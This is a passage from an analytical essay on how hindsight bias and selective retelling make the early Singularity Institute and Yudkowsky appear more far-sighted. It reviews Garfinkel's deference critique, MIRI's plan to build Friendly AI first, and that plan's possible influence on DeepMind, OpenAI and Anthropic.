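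| Outcome | Average estimate by people who had not heard an outcome | Average estimate by people who had heard this one |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People who thought an outcome had happened judged it much more likely, even though at least three of the four reports must have been false. The reported outcome also changed which details in the description they considered relevant.

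In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had heard an outcome to answer as if they hadn't heard it. They still overestimated its probability. In a third, he asked participants who knew the outcome to predict the answers of people who did not, and they overestimated again. Participants were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect in people's memories of their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), they asked people to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall those estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

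The basic effect has held up well. *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants. Knowing the outcome raised estimates of its likelihood by an average of about 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect.

Yudkowsky knew this research. He described the Gurkha experiment in an essay on how cognitive biases affect people's judgement of global risks, and he still lists the essay among the popular ones on his home page.

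Someone who knows that AI became powerful and that many experts came to fear it is likely to overestimate how foreseeable this outcome was in 2000 and how firmly the institute foresaw it. Fischhoff's result about relevance may matter even more. To a reader in 2026, a warning about unfriendly AI looks like the important part of an old document and a warning about nanotechnology looks like clutter, but in 2000 Yudkowsky would have said that both belonged to the same argument.

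The founders' worst fear, destruction by superhuman AI, has not yet come true. This doesn't remove hindsight bias, because people in Fischhoff's experiment only had to believe that an outcome was true to show it. Some writers already treat the matter as settled. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj assumes that the effective altruism movement was right and wonders whether being right led it to help build the technology.

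However, hindsight about AI's success can't have caused the first omissions. Wikipedia's article already had most of its gaps by 2011, before large neural networks had made the institute's concerns look prophetic. Hindsight better explains why so few people have noticed the gaps since. The experiments also measured people's estimates about events in a short text, which is very different from deciding what to include in a history.

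### Causes that the evidence can't separate

Only the explanation from embarrassment involves anyone wanting to keep something from readers, and even that doesn't require a false statement or a joint decision. The other explanations could all be true even if everyone was honest. An author can disown an essay because he thinks it is bad, an archivist can let a link break, and a newcomer can trust a summary that was accurate but incomplete.

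Histories may leave out the race with nanotechnology because writers disowned their early texts, because later accounts relied on summaries, or because historians favor what helps explain the present. Any of these would lead us to expect the omission, and they probably reinforced one another. A belief that no longer explains anything is easy to disown, and few people look for the original text once summaries leave the belief out.

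The conversion story, the need to be brief and concern for reputation are the hardest causes to separate in explaining why the post-2003 aim to build AI was forgotten. *Timelines* preserves more than MIRI does, but its compiler had both more space and more independence, so either could be the reason. A full-length history by MIRI's own staff would be a better test, because brevity would not be a good explanation if it too left out the years from 2003 to 2013. The staff might still sincerely remember the story as ending in 2003. Drafts or private messages about what to include could show whether they considered the later plans and chose to omit them, but nobody produced any in the 2025 dispute.

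## How the omissions change the field's apparent foresight

Omissions make a field look more far-sighted only if later writers leave out failed predictions more often than successful ones. If they left out both at the same rate, a short history would contain fewer predictions, but about the same share of them would have come true. The size of the effect doesn't depend on the writers' motives.

### The arithmetic of selective retelling

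Let r_h be the chance that a later writer mentions a prediction that came true (a hit), and let r_m be the chance that the writer mentions one that failed (a miss). If odds are the number of hits divided by the number of misses, then on average

apparent odds of being right = true odds × (r_h ÷ r_m).

Writers can make a forecaster's record look better or worse without saying anything false, by leaving out some of her predictions. Suppose she makes ten predictions and four come true, so she is right 40% of the time. If later writers mention each hit with a probability of 0.9 and each miss with a probability of 0.3, their readers hear of 3.6 hits and 1.8 misses on average, and she seems to have been right 67% of the time. If a critic mentions each hit with a probability of 0.3 and each miss with a probability of 0.9, readers hear of 1.2 hits and 5.4 misses on average, and she seems to have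 been right 18% of the time.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for the Singularity Institute, but the accounts compared earlier allow a rough estimate of r_m. None of the seven that cover the founding mentions the race with nanotechnology or gives a year in which the founders expected superhuman AI, so r_m in this small sample is zero for two of the clearest misses.

The formula treats every prediction as separate, but predictions often share a premise. Yudkowsky's forecast of January 2001 and the institute's forecast later that year both depended on his confidence in his own design for an AI. They count as two misses, although one mistaken belief explains both. Likewise, someone who repeats a correct argument in five essays has been right only once.

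The formula also assumes that people agree on which predictions came true. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, but some independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Vaguer predictions leave more room for disagreement, and a forecaster who judges his own predictions can choose the interpretation that makes them correct.

Readers can also miscount warnings that can't be scored yet. One example is the warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, which remains untested because no AI is yet superhuman across the board. Many readers will still count it as a hit because so many experts now share the worry. Suppose the invented forecaster also issued two warnings of this kind, and writers mention each with a probability of 0.9. On average, readers who count both as hits will hear of 5.4 hits and 1.8 misses, and will think she was right 75% of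 the time.

Forecasters are also remembered selectively. People write histories of AI safety because AI became powerful, and few people write about those who warned in 2000 of something that never arrived. Yudkowsky's record is unusual because he warned about both AI and nanotechnology.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel tried to put some of the misses back in 2022. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view because of who held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He gave six examples, which he himself called "cherry-picked":

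- Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to destroy humanity by default.
- He expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI, probably by about 2010.
- In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he was confident that a small team with little computing power could suddenly produce an AI that transforms the world.
- He treated his early arguments about the danger of AI as close to decisive.
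- He relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about consistent choices and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave.
- He did not seem to have taken these mistakes into account in public.

Garfinkel considered only the first two to be clearly failed predictions, though he thought the third would probably fail too. The fourth and fifth concern the strength of arguments, so they can't be counted as hits or misses, and, as he acknowledged, anyone who rejects his criticism of those arguments should ignore them. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

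He estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still regarded as extremely high. He disputed how certain people should be that AI will kill everyone, but not that the danger deserves attention.

One commenter defended Yudkowsky example by example, starting with his age. Yudkowsky was barely twenty in 1999, and the commenter recalled believing at school that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation in response, and spend years of their careers on it. Yudkowsky's youth is a reason to expect that his judgement has since improved, which is relevant to how far to trust him now. But it doesn't improve the field's record, because the institute's other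 founders and its donors were backing the judgement he had at twenty.

The commenter also noted that the institute had called its 2001 estimate "only a guess", and thought the range from 2005 to 2020 sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. A well-calibrated forecaster misses a 70% interval three times in ten, so one miss would be little evidence of overconfidence. This is a fair defence of both Yudkowsky and the institute, although the commenter supplied the percentage two decades later. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's forecast of nanotechnology, which he made with 95% confidence.

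Yudkowsky later disavowed his early writing. One commenter thought that someone who visibly learns from a mistake deserves more trust than someone who blames bad luck. Another answered that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from one's record. They were answering different questions, because what Yudkowsky learned is relevant to his reliability today but doesn't change how far-sighted the founders were in 2000.

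Garfinkel had found no passage in which Yudkowsky explained what his failed nanotechnology forecast had taught him about forecasting AI. Garfinkel's critic pointed to a 2021 dialogue in which Yudkowsky excuses the lack of probabilities on his 1999 dates by citing the habits of the time. Others in the thread questioned that account of the period. Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996, and by 1998 he was on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky. The founders' circle therefore already included someone with good ideas about how to score forecasts.

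The commenter's strongest complaint was that anyone could write an equally damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, so the list shows little about Yudkowsky in particular. This is partly right. A list made up almost entirely of mistakes has an r_h close to zero, and nobody can use it to work out his hit rate or compare him with people whose mistakes nobody has collected. But the two clear failures happened regardless of how Garfinkel chose his examples, so a historian can use them as evidence of what the institute expected in 2001 without comparing Yudkowsky with anyone else.

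The defence was also selective in places. Its writer at first claimed that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Hanson's predictions in the 2008 debate looked particularly bad, then added a correction saying that Christiano thought Hanson had come out ahead on whether progress would be sudden and concentrated in one place. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had found it plausible that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but had to qualify this in a footnote. There he quoted Yudkowsky's answer that the figure didn't "sound right" except for the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology.

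### Original ideas and accurate probabilities

An AI safety researcher replied differently, writing that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry" and that most people without embarrassing predictions avoided them by never making big claims. The researcher thought hindsight makes this hard to see, because readers who already know the arguments for AI risk underestimate how hard it was to invent them and how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

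Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this makes his probabilities reliable. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early because they become confident before the evidence justifies it. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky's influence was irrelevant, since his beliefs would have been just as accurate if people had come to the same ideas without him publishing anything.

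The reply about originality helps the field more than the man. Someone who works out early that a superhuman AI might have bad goals has shown real foresight about the danger, even if every date they gave was wrong. But that foresight is much weaker evidence for putting the probability of the danger at 99% rather than 5%.

The commenters disagreed about how much such a difference matters in practice. One pointed out that preventing a pandemic from ending humanity is useful only if AI doesn't end it anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI halves the value of that work, while a 99.99% chance reduces it by a factor of ten thousand. The commenter had heard the 99.99% figure attributed to Yudkowsky, but only second-hand.

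The safety researcher answered with a calculation in which deference makes much less difference. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and most researchers are 10% sure. Someone halves his figure to allow for overconfidence and then gives it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

The project now looks about twice as promising as it would if the person ignored Yudkowsky, but a twofold difference rarely settles a grant decision in such an uncertain area. The results differ so much because the pandemic example accepts extreme certainty as stated, while this one reduces it first. The critic objected that people shouldn't estimate an action's value from the chance that its supporters are right, because some actions are thousands of times more valuable than others.

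### Garfinkel's corrections

In a follow-up, Garfinkel conceded that his main claim needed more support. He had contrasted Yudkowsky's experience and originality with his track record without explaining how much weight to give each. He thought he should have either defended the claim properly or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are.

He also explained that a few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident prediction guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. His examples were the first that came to mind. When he realised he couldn't show they were representative, he dropped the broader claim and labelled the examples cherry-picked.

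He also reconsidered two of the disputable examples. On sudden progress, he now claimed only that the arguments available in the early or mid-2000s were too incomplete to justify great confidence. He thought he might remove the example about coherence arguments after commenters suggested a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky had meant.

None of these corrections concerns the failures of 1999 and 2001. They weaken the post's evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement in general, though Garfinkel still believed that the record suggested a bias towards dramatic, confident predictions. The case for restoring the dates to the history of the field doesn't depend on whether he was right about that bias.

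### What the missing dates hide

A reader who learns that the institute once guessed 2008 or 2010 will reasonably trust its later dates less. Those guesses mostly don't affect the case that AI is dangerous, because an argument that superhuman AI could have bad goals applies equally whether it arrives in 2010 or 2060. We also can't infer the best strategy from the dates, except that people who expect little time will hurry.

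Omitting the nanotechnology forecast changes how well Yudkowsky appears to have predicted danger. His warning about AI has no outcome yet, but he had earlier given a date by which nanotechnology would probably bring catastrophe, and that date has passed. A history that leaves out this forecast shows no failed extinction warnings from him, instead of one. One failure is limited evidence, and because nobody built an assembler, it doesn't show what people would have done with such a weapon.

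Leaving out dates can also hide a success. Vinge's window for the arrival of superhuman intelligence runs until the end of 2030. If it arrives by then, he will have forecast it thirty-seven years ahead, but people who know only his warnings about extinction won't know that. Kurzweil's forecast is less likely to be overlooked, because he keeps repeating that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can.

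Some people in the industry think these forecasts might still come true within their windows. In June 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind and head of Google DeepMind, predicted that in ten years people will realise that they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity" in 2026 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He has an interest in people believing this, and the remark is too vague to be evidence for or against a singularity by 2030. But it would be premature to record Vinge's forecast as a failure, and odd for histories to leave it out just before the result is known.

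Scoring forecasts as hits or misses also hides how close they came. If superhuman AI arrived in 2030, Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 2020 would be ten years early and a forecast of 2100 would be seventy years late, yet both would count as misses. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, which moved the most likely date from 2020 to about 2008, would be about twelve years further off than his first. A reader who knew none of these dates could not blame him for the error or see that his first estimate was closer.

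### What the missing assumption about programming hides

When histories leave out the institute's assumption that people would write AI by hand, the institute seems to have foreseen systems like today's. Readers who know that it worried about "advanced AI" in 2001 will naturally picture a large trained network. Its record of predicting how AI would be built looks much worse once the assumption is included.

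The institute was also confident about this route. In a text that Garfinkel quotes and dates to 2005 at the latest, Yudkowsky told potential recruits that the theory of AI was "a lot easier than the practice". He added that his current theory was considerably deeper than his published one and might let the project manage with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that builds on the earlier design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, though he said he had only skimmed it.

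In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected so much from a small team partly because a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the design of a mind can't be enormously complicated. Garfinkel granted that about ten million lines of code might be enough to train a system with a particular person's abilities. But he pointed out that this doesn't show whether insight or computing power is the main obstacle to building such a system, and the last decade of AI has needed a great deal of computing power.

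Some of the old safety arguments depended on hand-coding, so the mistake about the route affects them directly. It also affects the case for danger indirectly, through the expected speed of progress. If a few programmers can find the key idea and let their AI rewrite itself in a basement, the world gets no warning. Garfinkel regarded such a sudden jump as a core premise of the classic case for AI risk. He noted that Yudkowsky listed rapid gains in capability among its premises in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* devotes two chapters to such gains before it turns to an AI's goals.

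Yudkowsky's defender thought the premise was much less demanding. On this view, the danger is about the same whether AI takes a week or a year to move well past human ability, and the argument would change only if AI spent more than about five years near the human level. If so, Yudkowsky could be badly wrong about the basement and still right about the danger. If Garfinkel is right, anyone who puts the mistaken route back into the history should also conclude that the early arguments deserved less confidence at the time, even though people have since found arguments that don't need a sudden jump.

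Omitting the plan, even for brevity, also hides two good predictions that were in it alongside the programming language and the hand-built modules. These were that AI would help programmers and that it would be easier to create than superhuman brains.

### What the missing plan to build hides

Leaving out the institute's aim to build superhuman AI first mainly changes how its record on strategy looks. The institute then appears to have warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades and called for a halt when few people listened. In fact, it spent much of that time hoping that it or a similar group would build superhuman AI.

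Some of the credit for strategic foresight then belongs to critics of the plan to build AI first. In 2004 Wei Dai advised publicising the danger and studying human enhancement, which is close to what MIRI recommends now. Readers who don't know about the plan can't tell that he was disagreeing with it. His case for enhancing intelligence first is still open to dispute. Steven Byrnes argued in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. In his simplest model, extra geniuses would speed up both kinds of work, and humanity would reach the same outcome sooner.

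The omission also hides a point in the institute's favour. Oliver Habryka thought events had largely confirmed Carl Shulman's argument about a small team's freedom to stop, since MIRI ended its private research and changed course. He added that Yudkowsky had admitted all along that other strategies might be better.

MIRI deserves credit for stopping, but stopping was relatively easy when the research had already disappointed its leaders. MIRI never had to switch off a working system that seemed safe while competitors were catching up, the situation where Shulman's argument matters most.

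### The same argument in the laboratories

AI companies that take the danger seriously often defend their work with an argument that the institute's early supporters would recognise. They argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, that they can't stop everyone else, and that it is better for them to get there first because they are more careful than their competitors. Anthropic, for example, has described its existence as a bet of roughly this kind.

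Dai's critics and supporters argued about this resemblance in the comments on his December 2025 post. One commenter accused MIRI of the same mistake as OpenAI, which had started out wanting to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity and drifted into wanting to build it itself. Another, who still favoured a race to build Friendly AI, rejected the comparison. This commenter used "race" to mean solving alignment as fast as possible, not beating other people, and said OpenAI's methods seemed completely inadequate for that. The first commenter replied that MIRI had not been cooperative either, because it kept its research closed and didn't trust anyone else to build superintelligence.

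Yudkowsky wanted the theory of Friendly AI to be complete before anyone built the AI, while the companies build increasingly capable systems and study them as they go. The institute planned a small, private project, while the companies need investors, customers and huge amounts of computing power. These differences in method affect how likely each group is to succeed, but the argument has the same structure in both cases because it depends on the builders' belief that they are the careful ones.

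Dai doubted that anyone should rely on that belief. One participant suggested a more modest argument, that nobody should build superhuman AI, but if somebody is going to anyway, it may be right to build it first, provided you know how to align it. Dai said he might have been more forgiving if MIRI had said that nobody should build it while pursuing its own plan, but he couldn't remember it doing so and had found no such statement from before its recent turn. Even then he would not have endorsed the argument, because people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as reckless, and if five groups each build first because they think they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong.

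Dai also compared a safe AI to an encryption system. Some published proofs that an encryption method is secure have turned out, years later, to rely on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker can do, even though the whole research community had good reasons to look for flaws. Dai argued that AI is a much harder problem and that a small team working quickly and in secret would have far less help. He wanted thousands of leading researchers to examine a design over years or decades.

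His opponent thought this argument was too sweeping, because experts do build systems that are probably quite secure, and the failures of amateurs don't show that nobody can know when a system is safe. A team could try to solve the problem and build nothing if it failed. The disagreement is largely about whether such a team would recognise its own failure. Dai thought Yudkowsky's ideas were so far from working that the question never arose. He believed that if they had nearly worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

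The plan also depends on what the first developer can do with its lead. Dai objected that if an AI melted every GPU, the race would restart the next day as everyone built new ones. The companies' version of the argument has the same gap, since a careful developer's lead helps only if the developer can use it to make later systems safe too.

### Influence on DeepMind and OpenAI

Two groups can reach the same argument independently, so the similarity between the institute's argument and the companies' doesn't show that the companies got the idea from the institute. According to an article Dai cites in a footnote, Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. DeepMind was founded in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai could not find out why Yudkowsky made the introduction.

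Other writers tell much the same story. Hagey's *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a DeepMind co-founder and helping to connect the company to Thiel. A blogger's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, adds that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. These accounts may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

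The introduction alone does not explain Thiel's investment in DeepMind, and the reasons reported for his investing and later stopping have nothing to do with careful people building AI first. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, who he knew liked chess. At a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis talked about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths despite being worth the same number of points. Thiel agreed to a meeting the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history on LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

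The talk in 2000 is weak evidence for that argument too. Byrnes pointed out that Yudkowsky did not yet believe AI was dangerous. If the talk inspired Legg, it probably did so by making general AI seem possible and important. So the institute may have influenced DeepMind most through its early enthusiasm, which the conversion story presents as a mistake the institute soon corrected.

Byrnes doubted that DeepMind had been racing against MIRI, and noted that DeepMind took a very different technical approach. That doesn't settle the matter, but the claim that MIRI's plan started a race needs evidence that DeepMind's founders took the plan seriously, and Dai gave none. Dai also claimed that the plan made it harder for people who wanted to stop AI to attract attention and money. This claim doesn't depend on DeepMind, and it is more plausible, since the best-known organisation worried about AI was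 not calling for a halt.

Loose retellings can exaggerate such links. When a LessWrong post named the investor Jaan Tallinn alongside Thiel as a funder of DeepMind, Tallinn replied that he had missed the first round and that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company. The writer corrected the post.

OpenAI's connection to the institute is more distant. Hagey traces it through conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress. A rival's progress could prompt someone to start a company even if they had never heard the institute's arguments.

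The clearest contact between the argument and a future laboratory head is the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, in which Dario Amodei took part. He certainly heard Yudkowsky's case for building AI first, years before he co-founded Anthropic. But it may not have persuaded him, and he could easily have worked out something similar himself. A letter or early planning document in which a founder gave MIRI's argument as a reason for starting a company would be much better evidence.

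Even if the institute did not influence the companies, their experience helps in judging its strategy, because they have tried something like it. Hassabis now worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wants regulation to prevent it. *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, The Wire's review of Mallaby's book, describes a series of failed attempts to control AI developers, including a review panel for DeepMind's health work and OpenAI's non-profit board. Founders who care about safety have evidently found it hard to stay careful under competition. The institute hoped to avoid some of this pressure by staying small and finishing before anyone else was close, but it never had a working system, so nobody knows how it would have behaved with one.
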